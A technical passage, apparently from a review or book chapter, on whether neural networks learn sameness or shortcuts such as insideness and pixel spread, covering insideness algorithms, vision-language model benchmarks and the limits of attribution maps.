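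### Which errors training corrects first

Training measures a network's errors with a number called the loss. At each step, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then changes the weights in the direction that lowers it fastest. This calculation does not distinguish the intended rule from another that fits equally well. Gradient descent immediately strengthens features that already vary with the label, but at first it does little to strengthen those that become useful only after several layers have changed together.

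The PSVRT learning curves fit this description. Accuracy on the position label improved from the start, whereas accuracy on the same-different label stayed at chance for a long time, and in some runs it never rose. Kim and colleagues trained separate networks on the two labels, so they did not observe competition between them. But if position had also predicted the same-different label, the networks trained on that label would probably have learned position while they were still at chance. The runs that never rose above chance would then have ended with high accuracy, which would have hidden their failure to learn sameness.

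A constructed example shows how much pressure to learn comparison is left after a network has learned a shortcut. Half the image pairs match, and insideness gives the right answer on 95% of both the matching and the different pairs. The usual loss for one image is −ln P, where P is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A network that knows nothing assigns 0.5 to each class, so its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The best a network can do with insideness alone is to assign 0.95 to the class that insideness indicates. Its average loss is then

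−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

Using insideness has cut the network's loss by about 71%, to 0.20. Comparing shapes could have removed all of the loss at the start, but now it can remove only what remains.

The push that each image gives to the network's output shrinks as well. With this loss, the push equals the difference between 1 and the probability assigned to the correct class. At the start it is 0.5 for every image. Once the network has learned insideness, it is 0.05 for congruent images and 0.95 for conflict images. If ε is the share of conflict images, the average push towards the correct answers is

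(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε) = 2ε(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.05 this is 0.095, less than a fifth of its original value. For ε = 0.01 it is about 0.02, or 4% of the original. A unit that already detected sameness correctly would receive this training signal in full, but the earlier layers that would have to build such a unit may receive much less.

The network can also remove the remaining errors without comparing anything. If 5% of a training set of 28,000 images are conflict images, there are 1,400 of them, and a large network may be able to memorise them. Memorising them would lower the training loss as much as comparison would, but it would not help with new conflict images.

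A network that learns an easy cue first may still learn to compare shapes later, even from a weak training signal, if training lasts long enough or the network starts with useful features. Funke and colleagues' ResNet-50 had already learned about shapes from photographs, which may be why it reached 100% on problem 8, where position alone gives a high score.

### Theory and experiments from 2025 and 2026

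Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, offer a mathematical account of why networks learn some cues early. They distinguish a core feature, which always agrees with the label, from a shortcut feature, which the network relies on more than it should. They show that, at the start of training, a network first learns the patterns that account for most of the variation among the training images. If a shortcut produces much of that variation, the network learns it quickly. Noise in the images can hide the core feature if it is stronger than the variation due to that feature.

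An experiment with coloured handwritten digits illustrates this. The network had to separate digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, and colour partly predicted the answer. It quickly learned to use colour and only later came to rely mainly on the digits themselves. Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on colour, even though the noise was unrelated to the answer.

Li and colleagues then ask which feature the network relies on in the long run. They model training as a game in which each image is a player that can support either the part of the network that detects the core feature or the part that detects the shortcut. An image's payoff is the drop in its own loss. In this model, training on all the images at once favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the core feature. In their experiment with coloured digits, smaller batches also reduced the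 network's reliance on colour.

The proofs make the strong assumptions that the network is fully connected, that it uses a squared-error loss, and that each image has exactly one core feature and one shortcut. The long-run result also assumes that the network forms separate parts for the two features early in training. For shape comparison, forming such a part may be the main difficulty. Kim and colleagues trained on batches of only 50 images, and many of their runs still never learned sameness, even with no competing shortcut. Small batches may therefore help a network that can already compare shapes somewhat, but there is no reason to expect them to create that ability.

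Li and colleagues' result about early learning probably applies to pixel spread, although they did not study insideness. A weighted sum of pixels can roughly measure spread, and moving the small curve changes the spread a lot. No such sum corresponds to sameness between random curves, so sameness is unlikely to be among the first patterns a network learns.

Tong and Pehlevan's theory concerns whether a network can develop the units it needs to compare two inputs. These units have opposite weights for the two inputs, so the network can subtract one from the other. Whether training changes the network enough to produce them depends on settings such as the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights. The proofs cover only exact equality between lists of random numbers. These lists contain no shortcut, so the theory does not predict which cue the network would use if there were one.

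How strongly a cue predicts the label also matters. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this with traces of JPEG compression, which people rarely notice. They defined 22 compression settings and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. They then trained ResNet-50s on versions of ImageNet that differed in how many images had their class's setting. The remaining images had a random setting.

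As that share rose, the networks relied more on compression. Their accuracy rose on test images with the same link between class and compression, but fell on the original test images. When the link was weak, accuracy on the original images did not noticeably fall. With 22 settings for 1,000 classes, about 45 classes shared each setting on average, so a network still had to recognise objects to do well. In a same-different task with two classes, however, insideness alone can give almost every answer. Comparison also seems harder to learn than object recognition, so a weaker correlation might do harm. Stojnić and colleagues did not test relations between shapes.

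Ordinary training lowers the loss on the images the network has just seen, whereas meta-learning lowers the loss on further images after the network has learned from a few examples. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this favours learning sameness, because details such as the angles of particular shapes seldom help across types. But if matching shapes were nested in every type, insideness would also help across all of them. A network could learn the nesting rule from the first few images and apply it to the rest, so meta-learning would not favour comparing shapes.

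## Whether networks detect insideness at all

A threshold on pixel spread does well on problem 8 without detecting insideness, so we should be careful about describing any shortcut as insideness. Whether a point lies inside a curve can depend on a single pixel at the far side of the image, so a network may rely on something simpler that usually goes with insideness. Several studies have examined this by testing networks on insideness or closed contours with no shapes to compare.

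### Two exact procedures

In the constructed example below, # marks the pixels of a closed curve. A is inside the curve, and B is outside it, in a notch that opens at the top.

```
. . . . . . . . .
. # # # . # # # .
. # . # B # . # .
. # A # # # . # .
. # . . . . . # .
. # # # # # # # .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The pixels next to A and B are misleading about which point is inside the curve. Seven of the eight pixels around B belong to the curve, compared with five of the eight around A. Whether A is inside also depends on distant pixels. Erasing one pixel from the right-hand side of the curve, five columns from A, would open the curve and leave A outside.

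In *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021) describe two procedures from earlier work by the vision researcher Shimon Ullman that always determine insideness correctly. They apply these procedures to digital Jordan curves, which are closed chains of pixels that join edge to edge and never cross or touch themselves.

One procedure draws a straight line, or ray, from the point to the border of the image and counts how often it crosses the curve. Each crossing takes the ray from inside to outside or back, and the ray must end outside, so an odd count means the point is inside. A ray from B to the right crosses the curve twice, so B is outside. A ray from A to the right first runs along the three pixels at the bottom of the notch. The curve turns upwards at both ends of this stretch, so the ray touches the curve there without crossing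 it. The ray then crosses the right-hand side, so the count is one and A is inside, whereas counting the touch as a crossing would wrongly place A outside.

A horizontal ray can meet a curve in five ways, and only three of them are crossings. The curve may pass straight through the ray, or run along it and leave on the opposite side, either from top to bottom or from bottom to top. If it leaves on the side it came from, above or below, the ray has only touched it. Villalobos and colleagues cover all five cases with one sum. Let X(i, j) be 1 if the pixel in row i and column j belongs to the curve and 0 otherwise, and let N be the width of the image. For a point in row i and column j, the sum is

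X(i, j)·X(i+1, j) + X(i, j+1)·X(i+1, j+1) + … + X(i, N)·X(i+1, N)

Each term is 1 only where a curve pixel has another curve pixel directly below it. A crossing adds 1 to the sum, and a touch adds 0 or 2, so the sum is odd exactly when the point is inside. The sum is 1 for A and 2 for B, so A is inside and B is outside.

The other procedure labels every border pixel "outside" and spreads the label inwards. At each step, the label spreads from every labelled pixel to its eight neighbours, and the procedure then removes it from any pixel on the curve. In the example, the label reaches the mouth of the notch in the first step and B in the second, and the third step changes nothing. Nine white pixels, including A, never receive the label, so they are inside. Because the label can move diagonally, the curve keeps it out only if the curve's pixels join edge to edge. If the curve's bottom-left corner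 pixel were white, the two pixels next to it would meet only at a corner, and the label would leak between them into the interior.

### What networks can represent

Villalobos and colleagues proved that fairly small networks can carry out either procedure exactly. For the ray, they used dilated convolutions, whose filters take inputs from pixels some distance apart. The first layer marks every curve pixel that has another curve pixel below it. The remaining layers add up these marks along the ray. The first of these adds neighbouring pairs, the second adds sums two pixels apart, the third adds sums four pixels apart, and so on, so about log₂ N layers cover the whole ray.

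The last two layers compute whether the total is even. For each even number k, three units output how far the total exceeds k − ½, k and k + ½ respectively, or 0 if it doesn't. The sum of their outputs, weighted by 2, −4 and 2, is 1 if the total is k and 0 if it is any other whole number. For an image N pixels wide, this takes about 3N/2 filters, or 63 when N is 42.

A convolutional LSTM can carry out the spreading procedure. It is a recurrent network, which applies the same operation to an image repeatedly and keeps a memory between steps. A single filter covering 3 by 3 pixels is enough for an image of any size, because the network can run for more steps on a larger image. One part of the network expands the label and another blocks it at the curve. A simpler recurrent network with one unit per pixel can also do this.

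These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. A network could not realistically memorise the curves instead, because there are more than 10⁴⁷ possible digital Jordan curves in an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

### What trained networks learned

Villalobos and colleagues then trained networks to label every pixel of an image as inside or outside. They generated three families of curves in images of 42 by 42 pixels. Polar curves are polygons drawn around a centre, with up to 24 corners in the most complex version. Spiral curves wind around themselves, and Digs curves are rectangles with channels cut into them. Each set had 95,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They counted an image as correct only if the network correctly labelled every pixel that wasn't on the curve.

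Several networks came close to 100% accuracy on new curves from the family used in training. These included the network with dilated convolutions, a two-layer convolutional LSTM, and U-Net (a CNN widely used to outline structures in medical images). The single-layer LSTM did much worse, even on its training images, although the proof shows that it can represent a perfect solution. A version of the ray network with one long filter in place of the dilated layers also did much worse. Training failed to find the solutions that these two networks could represent.

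The successful networks had not learned a general solution either. Networks trained on Polar curves with few corners failed on Polar curves with more corners. Those trained on the most complex Polar curves succeeded on simpler ones but failed on the other families. Training on Polar and Spiral curves together did not reliably improve performance on Digs, and it lowered the dilated network's accuracy on both training families by more than six percentage points. Two networks designed to segment photographs also failed to generalise, whether the researchers adapted their existing weights or trained them from scratch.

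To see what the dilated network had learned, the researchers looked for the images that activated its units most. One unit in an early layer responded to parallel lines close together, and one in a later layer responded to the open space at the centre of a spiral. A network can use such features to find the inside of a familiar kind of curve without tracing the curve or counting crossings. The two-layer LSTM spread a label inwards from the border, but it also spread the label from the curve in both directions, because it had not learned to stop the label there.

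A change in training solved much of this problem. Villalobos and colleagues trained recurrent networks on small images of randomly wandering curves, which need fewer steps, and then ran them for longer on larger images. The two-layer LSTM did best when trained on images of 18 by 18 pixels, and a simpler recurrent network on images of 14 by 14. Both then labelled at least 80% of the images correctly in each of the three families, none of which they had trained on. When trained on wandering curves at the full 42 by 42 pixels, the same two networks got less than 40% of the Spiral and Digs images right. In the step-by-step outputs of the LSTM trained on small images, the label spreads from the border and stops at the curve.

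This is good evidence that a network can learn insideness, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers gave the LSTM a starting state in which the border was already marked "outside". The training labels also marked every pixel as inside or outside, whereas a same-different task has one label for the whole image, which doesn't indicate what is inside anything. The CNNs and vision transformers in the same-different studies also lack the repeated local steps that made the general solution learnable. If such a network learns a cue related to nesting, the cue seems more likely to resemble the features specific to each family of curves than either exact procedure.

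Networks can still learn to spread a label from less detailed feedback. In *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning*, Mollard, Wacongne and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to find the far end of a curve on a 15-by-15-pixel grid. The only feedback was a reward for a correct choice, and the networks learned to spread extra activity along the curve. But the researchers had built in a gate that kept the activity from spreading to empty pixels, so the networks didn't have to learn where to stop. Following a curve is also a different task from telling the inside of a closed curve from its outside.

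### A dot inside or outside a contour

In Baker and colleagues' enclosure test, the network gave only one answer per image, classifying a red dot as inside or outside the image's only closed contour. Each image also contained 22 open fragments of similar contours, to prevent the network from succeeding through simpler cues, such as the presence of a line near the dot. The closed contour was between a sixth and a third of the image's width.

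The researchers used two CNNs already trained on ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 and the older, shallower AlexNet. They held back a tenth of their 2,000 images for testing. When they froze AlexNet's features and trained only its last layer, it scored 51%, which is chance. When they trained all of its weights, it reached 74%. ResNet-50, which they trained only the second way, reached 99.8%.

They then tested both fully trained networks, without further training, on images with different contours:

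| Test images | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of contour as in training | 74% | 99.8% |
| Contours drawn through 16 control points instead of 10 | 63% | 76.7% |
| Squares and fragments of squares | 65% | 59.7% |
| Closed contour enlarged to 80% of the image's width | 57% | 60.0% |

Baker and colleagues report about 66% accuracy on new shapes, which matches the average of the four scores in the middle two rows. Each of these tests had only 60 images, so a network that guessed would score 60% or more about 8% of the time. The scores on the enlarged contours are therefore weak evidence of any ability.

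Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks were answering "inside" when the dot was close to a contour, and they used the enlarged contours to test this. Many positions inside a large contour are far from the contour itself, so a network that relied on closeness should do badly. Both networks did badly, but they had also never seen such a large closed contour in training, and ResNet-50 did just as badly on squares of the usual size.

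The researchers therefore mapped AlexNet's errors around one closed contour. They moved the dot to every possible position and recorded each answer, once with the contour alone and once with fragments around it. AlexNet answered "inside" for almost every position within the contour. With the contour alone, it also answered "inside" for most positions outside, including three of the image's four corners. With fragments present, it wrongly answered "inside" in several separate patches. These patches did not match the places where fragments nearly closed or where the image was most crowded, so closeness to a contour didn't explain the errors either.

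Some of these errors are weaker evidence than others because they involve cases that AlexNet was not trained on. In the training images, outside dots were never within 23 pixels of the image's edge, so none were in a corner, and no contour appeared without fragments. The patches of errors in the image with fragments are better evidence, because that image resembled the training set.

Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks did not use the enclosure relation, and suggested that they might combine the dot's position in the image with its distance from contours. The first conclusion is well supported for AlexNet, which often answered wrongly even on familiar images. It is less well supported for ResNet-50, partly because the researchers report no map of its answers. ResNet-50 also made almost no errors on the kind of contour it was trained on, so it had clearly learned something more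 precise than the dot's rough position. The closed contours in training were only about 40 to 75 pixels wide, so it could have learned what a dot surrounded by a smooth contour of that size looks like. That would be a form of insideness limited to one kind of contour, which fits its failures on squares and large contours.

People had no such difficulty. Six students saw 150 of the training images for half a second each, without being told the rule, and learned after each answer whether it was right. They were close to their best performance by the second block of 50 images. On the three sets of new contours, where they received no feedback, they did about as well as at the end of training. The difference from the networks is large, although the group was small and five of the six had already taken part in the same-different experiment.

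### Closed and open contours

A curve has an inside only if it is closed, so a network that cannot detect closed contours cannot detect insideness in general. In Funke and colleagues' closed-contour experiment, a network that saw only small patches could rely on a local cue, the loose ends of short lines, instead of detecting closure.

A lone open contour is easy to detect locally from its loose ends, so Funke and colleagues added 10 to 25 open lines, called flankers, to each image. They generated the images in pairs with identical flankers. The main contour was closed in one image and had a gap of 20 to 50 pixels in the other. The main contour had three to nine straight edges, and each flanker had one or two segments between 32 and 64 pixels long.

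The cue remained because flanker segments were nearly always too long to fit in one of the network's patches, while the edges of the main contour could be shorter. The researchers had matched the two classes closely, and they found this cue only by training a network that could not detect features larger than a patch.

The full ResNet-50 did not depend heavily on this cue, since it still did well when flankers had one long and one short segment, which put short edges with loose ends in both classes. This was one of 15 sets of altered images, on which its results varied widely:

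| ResNet-50's accuracy | What changed in the images |
|---|---|
| Stayed high (7 sets) | No flankers, uneven flankers, extra open contours or an extra dashed one, more edges, or smooth contours up to 100 pixels wide |
| Fell somewhat (2 sets) | Smooth contours 150 pixels wide, or lines without the grey pixels that soften their borders |
| At or near chance (6 sets) | Different line widths or colours, or dashed smooth contours |

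The first row shows that the network could handle new shapes and new arrangements, which is evidence against it using a simple local cue. The other rows show that its method also depended on how the lines looked. People, by contrast, scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black, slightly higher than on the original images.

Funke and colleagues point out that these failures don't prove the network was unable to tell closed contours from open ones. It may have been able to do so for lines it could detect, but failed to detect lines of a new width or colour.

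### Vision-language models

The studies described so far trained networks for the task. Vision-language models answer questions about images without such training, so a benchmark can test whether they already perceive global structure. In *TopoPerception*, Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) use maze-like black-and-white patterns that fall into three classes by their topology, meaning properties that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces or holes. They argue that these properties leave no local shortcut, because no small part of the image reveals them.

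Every image came with the same five-option multiple-choice question. Three options were correct for 100 images each, and two were never correct. Guessing among all five would score 20%, and always choosing the same valid option would score 33.3%. On the coarsest images (29 by 29 cells), seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 12% and 33.3%. Each model also chose any given option about as often for one class of image as for another, which indicates that the image had little or no influence on the answer.

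Zhou and colleagues note that, within each company's models, those with stronger reasoning scored lower, and suggest that reasoning in words may interfere with perception. Their data suggest a simpler explanation, that the ranking reflects which answer letters the models preferred rather than how well they saw. If a model's answers don't depend on the image, its accuracy is one third of the share of answers that name a valid option. OpenAI's o3 scored 12%, which would mean it chose a valid option about 36% of the time. It did strongly favour one of the two options that were never correct.

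The results also do not show that neural networks in general cannot perceive topology. An earlier study by the same group, *Mitigating data bias and ensuring reliable evaluation of AI models* (2025), trained networks on images of this kind and found that convolutional models did better than transformers.

More recent models do better on a direct test of nesting. For *CurveBench*, Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) showed models hand-drawn images of closed curves that don't touch and asked for a complete list of which region lies directly inside which. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. The hard set includes mazes, contour maps and crowded images.

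| Model | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.9% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29.4% | 7.0% |

Guessing would almost never get a whole structure right, so Gemini's 71.1% shows some ability to perceive nesting, at least in simple drawings. Most of its errors came from missing a curve or counting one twice. On the easy images, 22% of its answers had the wrong number of regions, and another 7% had the right number but the wrong nesting. On the hard images, the figures were 56% and 16%. Companies have released stronger models since this test, so current systems may score higher.

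Mohseni and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the easy images. Its accuracy rose from 21.7% to 31.7% on new easy images, but only from 7.9% to 9.0% on the hard images, or five more images out of 456. As with the networks of Villalobos and colleagues, training on one kind of curve helped little with others. Letting the model reason at greater length helped more. Before this training, doubling the limit on its answers from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) raised its accuracy on easy images from 2.8% to 21.7%.

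Even when a model's errors resemble a person's, they can be hard to interpret. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) tested whether vision-language models can trace lines and found that most seemed to rely on rough position and colour. The results of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied with difficulty roughly as expected if they were tracing, but their accuracy was too low for the researchers to tell whether they were tracing inaccurately or using better rules of thumb.

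### When to call a shortcut insideness

Researchers can show that nesting predicts the label in a set of images just by counting nested pairs. To show that a network detects nesting, they also have to rule out that it is responding to other properties that usually change with nesting. They can do this with pairs of images that differ in insideness but match on one of these properties. The table gives constructed examples for a large and a small curve.

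| Rival cue | Image pair that separates it from insideness |
|---|---|
| Pixel spread, or distance between the curves' centres | The small curve lies within one arm of a horseshoe-shaped contour, or in the horseshoe's opening at the same distance from its centre |
| Spacing between the contours | The small curve lies just inside the large one, or just outside it with the same smallest gap |
| Relative size | The small curve moves out of the large one and neither changes size |
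| Position in the image | The small curve stays in place while the large one moves away |

The horseshoe pair is a strict test of the variance rule from problem 8. Every term in the variance formula is the same for both images, so a threshold on pixel spread must classify them the same way, while a network that detects insideness should tell them apart.

Passing these tests on familiar contours would justify only a limited claim, such as that the network detects insideness for smooth contours of this size. ResNet-50 may have learned something like this in the dot experiment. A general claim also requires correct answers on other families of curves, including spirals and notched shapes, where the inside does not look like the middle of a blob. If the network fails on those, a control should test whether it still detects the lines, because a failure to detect them could be mistaken for a failure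 to detect insideness. For example, a simple readout of the network's features could be trained to classify whether the large curve lies left or right of the image's centre.

None of the studies of problem 8 described above separated insideness from alternative cues in this way, so "position cue" is a safer name for what those networks learned.

Balancing insideness across the "same" and "different" classes can leave another cue in place, such as how widely the black pixels are spread. In a constructed example, half of the pairs in each class are nested, so insideness alone scores 50%, but the separate pairs lie close together when the shapes match and far apart when they differ. A network that answers "different" only when the black pixels are widely spread is right on every matching pair and half of the different ones, so it scores 75% without comparing shapes or detecting insideness.

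## What attribution maps reveal and what they miss

An attribution map shows how much each pixel or region of an image contributed to a network's output. If a network answers "same" because one curve lies inside another, a map of that answer might reveal this shortcut without any new test images. However, the map depends heavily on the method used to produce it. Most methods also score each pixel separately, although sameness and insideness are relations between two shapes.

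### How the maps are made

Integrated gradients compares an image with a baseline, which is an image that should contain no useful information, such as a uniformly black one. It fades the baseline gradually into the image and measures, at each stage, how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the network's score for its answer. Write x for the image, x′ for the baseline and f for the score. The relevance of pixel i is then

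Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The integral is the average sensitivity of the score to the pixel during the fade, and the factor before it is the change in the pixel's own value. Added over all pixels, the relevances equal the change in the score:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

This property, called completeness, means the map accounts for the whole difference between the two scores. It can also be used to check the calculation, because a computer approximates the integral with a sum over many small steps. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used up to 30,000 steps per image and discarded any map whose total was still more than 1% off.

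For black curves on a white background, the baseline determines which pixels can receive relevance. Suppose black pixels have the value 0 and white pixels the value 1. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every pixel on a curve, so the curves get no relevance however much the network depends on them. With a white baseline, the background gets none, including the gap between two nested curves. A grey baseline allows both the curves and the background to receive relevance.

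Grad-CAM uses the feature maps in a CNN's last convolutional layer, each of which shows where one learned feature occurs in the image. It weights each map by the sensitivity of the class score to that map, averaged over all positions. It then adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In a ResNet-50 that takes 224 by 224 pixel images, this layer has only 7 by 7 positions, so each position corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. A contour and the gap beside it can easily fall into the same square. Earlier layers have finer grids, but *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that the maps they produce are usually noisy.

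Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's score, f(x), backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If two units contributed 3 and 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to f(x). LRP needs no baseline, but it has several rules for dividing the relevance, and they can produce very different maps.

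### Signs of an insideness shortcut

No published attribution map seems to expose an insideness shortcut in a same-different task. The nearest case is the map from Funke and colleagues' closed-contour experiment, which highlighted the loose ends of short lines. That network adds up separate contributions from small patches, so a map of those contributions fully explains its answer. A network that detects nesting has to combine information from distant parts of the image, so its map would be harder to interpret.

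In a constructed example, a small curve lies inside a large one. The two have the same shape except for one dent in the small curve, and the network wrongly answers "same". Several patterns in an attribution map of this answer could suggest that the network used insideness instead of comparing shapes, but each also has another explanation.

| Pattern in the map | Shortcut it suggests | Another explanation |
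|---|---|---|
| Strong relevance in the gap between the contours | Nesting | The network compares the outlines by checking whether the gap is even |
| Relevance that grows with distance from the centre of the image | Pixel spread | The most distinctive parts of the outlines lie far from the centre |
| No relevance on the dent | Any rule that ignores shape | The network compares the shapes too coarsely to register the dent |

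The pattern for pixel spread follows from the formula for integrated gradients. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the black pixels, with weights equal to their squared distances from the centre. The score's sensitivity to each pixel is then constant, so with a white baseline the relevance of a black pixel is proportional to its weight. A black pixel 60 pixels from the centre gets four times the relevance of one 30 pixels from the centre, whatever the curves look like.

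A stricter test uses the same image without the dent as the baseline. Only the pixels that differ between the two images can then receive relevance, and by completeness their total relevance equals the difference between the network's two scores. If that difference is close to zero, the dent had almost no effect on the answer. But running the network on both images and subtracting the scores gives the same number, so this test doesn't need an attribution map.

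Attribution maps can also miss the cause of an error when a network responds to the absence of a cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 that learned to tell sheep from cows with the help of a red patch planted in the training images. It misclassified a sheep in an image without the patch, and a Grad-CAM map could not show why, because there was no patch to highlight. The patch's role became clear only when the researchers traced the error to the training images that had influenced it most. A network that relies on insideness could similarly misclassify two matching curves that lie side by side, and no pixel would correspond to the missing nesting.

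### Maps of networks trained on sameness

Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, published maps for networks that had learned to judge sameness. They compared a ResNet-50 with six object-centred models, which use attention in various ways to separate objects from each other and from the background. The tasks included the ordinary same-different task, choosing which of two shapes matched a third, and two harder tasks that involved comparing the relations within pairs of shapes. All the networks trained on SVRT curves.

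The researchers made integrated-gradients maps for sample images of the kind used in training and of 13 other kinds with different-looking shapes. In all four tasks, ResNet-50's relevance covered the whole canvas, with some concentration on the shapes. Most of the object-centred models focused on the shapes and largely ignored the background. The main exception was a vision transformer pretrained on images with captions, whose maps were more diffuse. Another model, SA-RN, gave more relevance to the background than the rest in the same-different task.

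Focusing on the shapes did not ensure that a model learned a general rule, since the six models averaged only 67% to 80% on unfamiliar kinds of shapes in the same-different task. Puebla and Bowers conclude that separating the objects is not enough for a network to learn relations that carry over to new shapes.

The maps are rough evidence. Puebla and Bowers judged them by eye and give no numerical measure of how much relevance fell on the shapes. They plotted relevance on a logarithmic scale, which makes weak values easier to see, so a canvas that looks fully covered may contain only a small part of the total. They also used a black baseline. If the networks received black as 0, the black outlines couldn't have any relevance, and the apparent focus on the shapes must come from white pixels near or inside them. But the baseline alone doesn't explain why ResNet-50 differed from the other models,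 because Puebla and Bowers used it for all of them.

Even a perfect attribution map with all its relevance on the two shapes would not show how the network used them. The network would need both shapes whether it compared their outlines or checked if the small one was inside the large one.

### Two functions with the same map

A small example shows why. Let x and y be two inputs that each represent one region of an image, and let both equal 1. One network computes the product xy and another computes the average (x + y)/2. The baseline is zero for both inputs, so both equal α during the fade.

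The sensitivity of the product to x is y, which rises from 0 to 1 during the fade and has a mean of 1/2. The sensitivity of the average to x is 1/2 throughout. Each input therefore gets a relevance of 1/2 in both networks, so the maps are identical.

| | Product xy | Average (x + y)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output when x = y = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance of x | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Relevance of y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output when x = 1 and y = 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
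| Mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y | 1 | 0 |

The inputs interact only in the product, where the effect of changing x depends on y. The mixed second derivative measures this interaction, and it is 1 for the product and 0 for the average.

Maps of several images may distinguish the product of two inputs from their average if the maps keep the signs of the relevances. Suppose x and y can each be 1 or −1. Their product is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so it computes a simple same-different judgment. The product gives both inputs a relevance of xy/2, whereas the average gives them x/2 and y/2. These maps agree when both inputs are 1 and disagree in the other three cases. For example, if x = 1 and y = −1, the product gives −1/2 to both inputs, while the average gives 1/2 to x and −1/2 to y.

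Even this difference disappears if the maps show only the size of the relevances, because every value is then 1/2 for both functions in all four cases. Puebla and Bowers plotted absolute values, so their maps could not have shown such a difference.

Any method that gives each pixel a single number has this difficulty, not only integrated gradients. Such a method has to divide the effect of an interaction among the pixels involved, so the resulting map cannot show an effect that depends on two pixels jointly.

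### Attribution to pairs of regions

One remedy is to assign relevance to pairs. Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, use the mixed second derivative to measure interactions between the inputs of a network. For images, they extend Grad-CAM to a method called Taylor-CAM, which calculates how much the importance of one region would change if the features of another region changed. For the two inputs above, this amounts to

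x · ∂²f/∂x∂y

which is 1 for the product and 0 for the average. In a real network each region has many features, so Taylor-CAM adds up the effects of all of them. It then squares the result, because a rise and a fall in importance both indicate an interaction.

Lerman and colleagues tested Taylor-CAM on a Relation Network, which relates pairs of image locations. The network had learned to answer questions about images of six coloured shapes. For each type of question, they took 20 images the network had answered correctly and marked the object in the question and the object that determined the answer. Taylor-CAM succeeded if its strongest pair of regions overlapped the marked pair. Grad-CAM, which ranks only single regions, succeeded if its top two regions included both objects. The table also gives results for GLIDER, an earlier method for detecting interactions.

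| Question | Taylor-CAM | Grad-CAM | GLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which shape is closest to this object? | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Which shape is furthest from it? | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| How many objects have the same shape as it? | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Taylor-CAM was clearly better than Grad-CAM on the question about the closest shape, but with so few images, its leads on the other two questions could be due to chance. Only the last question requires comparing shapes, and Taylor-CAM missed the right pair on it in 8 of 20 images. In a separate study, ten people tried to guess the type of question from Taylor-CAM's four strongest pairs. They were right 76%, 55% and 48% of the time for the three types, compared with 44%, 14% and 30% when they saw Grad-CAM's results.

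Lerman and colleagues also used Taylor-CAM to expose a shortcut in a network trained to answer "stop" if an image contained both a car and a yield sign, and "go" otherwise. Rectangles stood for cars, triangles for signs, and a red triangle for the yield sign. In some images, the strongest pairs linked the car to the yield sign, as expected, but in others they linked one car to all the other cars. The researchers worked out that every object in an image had a different colour, so if no car was red, the red object had to be the yield sign, and the network could answer by checking only the cars. This explanation fits the maps, but the researchers report no test with altered images to confirm it.

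BiLRP, a pairwise version of LRP that Eberle, Büttner and colleagues introduced in 2020, explains networks that score the similarity of two inputs. It assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each input, so it suits a network that receives each shape in a separate image better than one that receives both shapes in the same image.

An interaction between two shapes does not prove that a network compares them. Whether one shape is inside the other also depends on both shapes, so a network that uses insideness should show a strong interaction too. Even the pixel-spread rule for problem 8 produces an interaction, because the variance of the black pixels depends on the distance between the curves' centres.

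Interactions can also arise from the way a network converts its score into a probability. Suppose a network adds x and y and converts the sum into the probability 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)). The mixed second derivative of the sum is zero, but that of the probability is about −0.08 when x = y = 1. In many networks, each unit outputs either zero or its input unchanged. This makes the score piecewise linear, with mixed second derivatives of zero within each piece, so any interaction found in the probability comes from the conversion. Lerman and colleagues used smooth units instead in some experiments, which avoids this problem.

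A finer map of pairs might show whether a network compares shapes or detects nesting. A test could use a task that treats rotated shapes as the same, with an inner curve that is a smaller copy of the outer one turned by 90 degrees. A network that compares the shapes part by part should link each corner of the inner curve to the matching corner of the outer curve, a quarter turn away. A network that detects nesting would not need to favour those pairs and might instead link each stretch of the inner curve to the nearest stretch of the outer one.

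### Checking maps against a known answer

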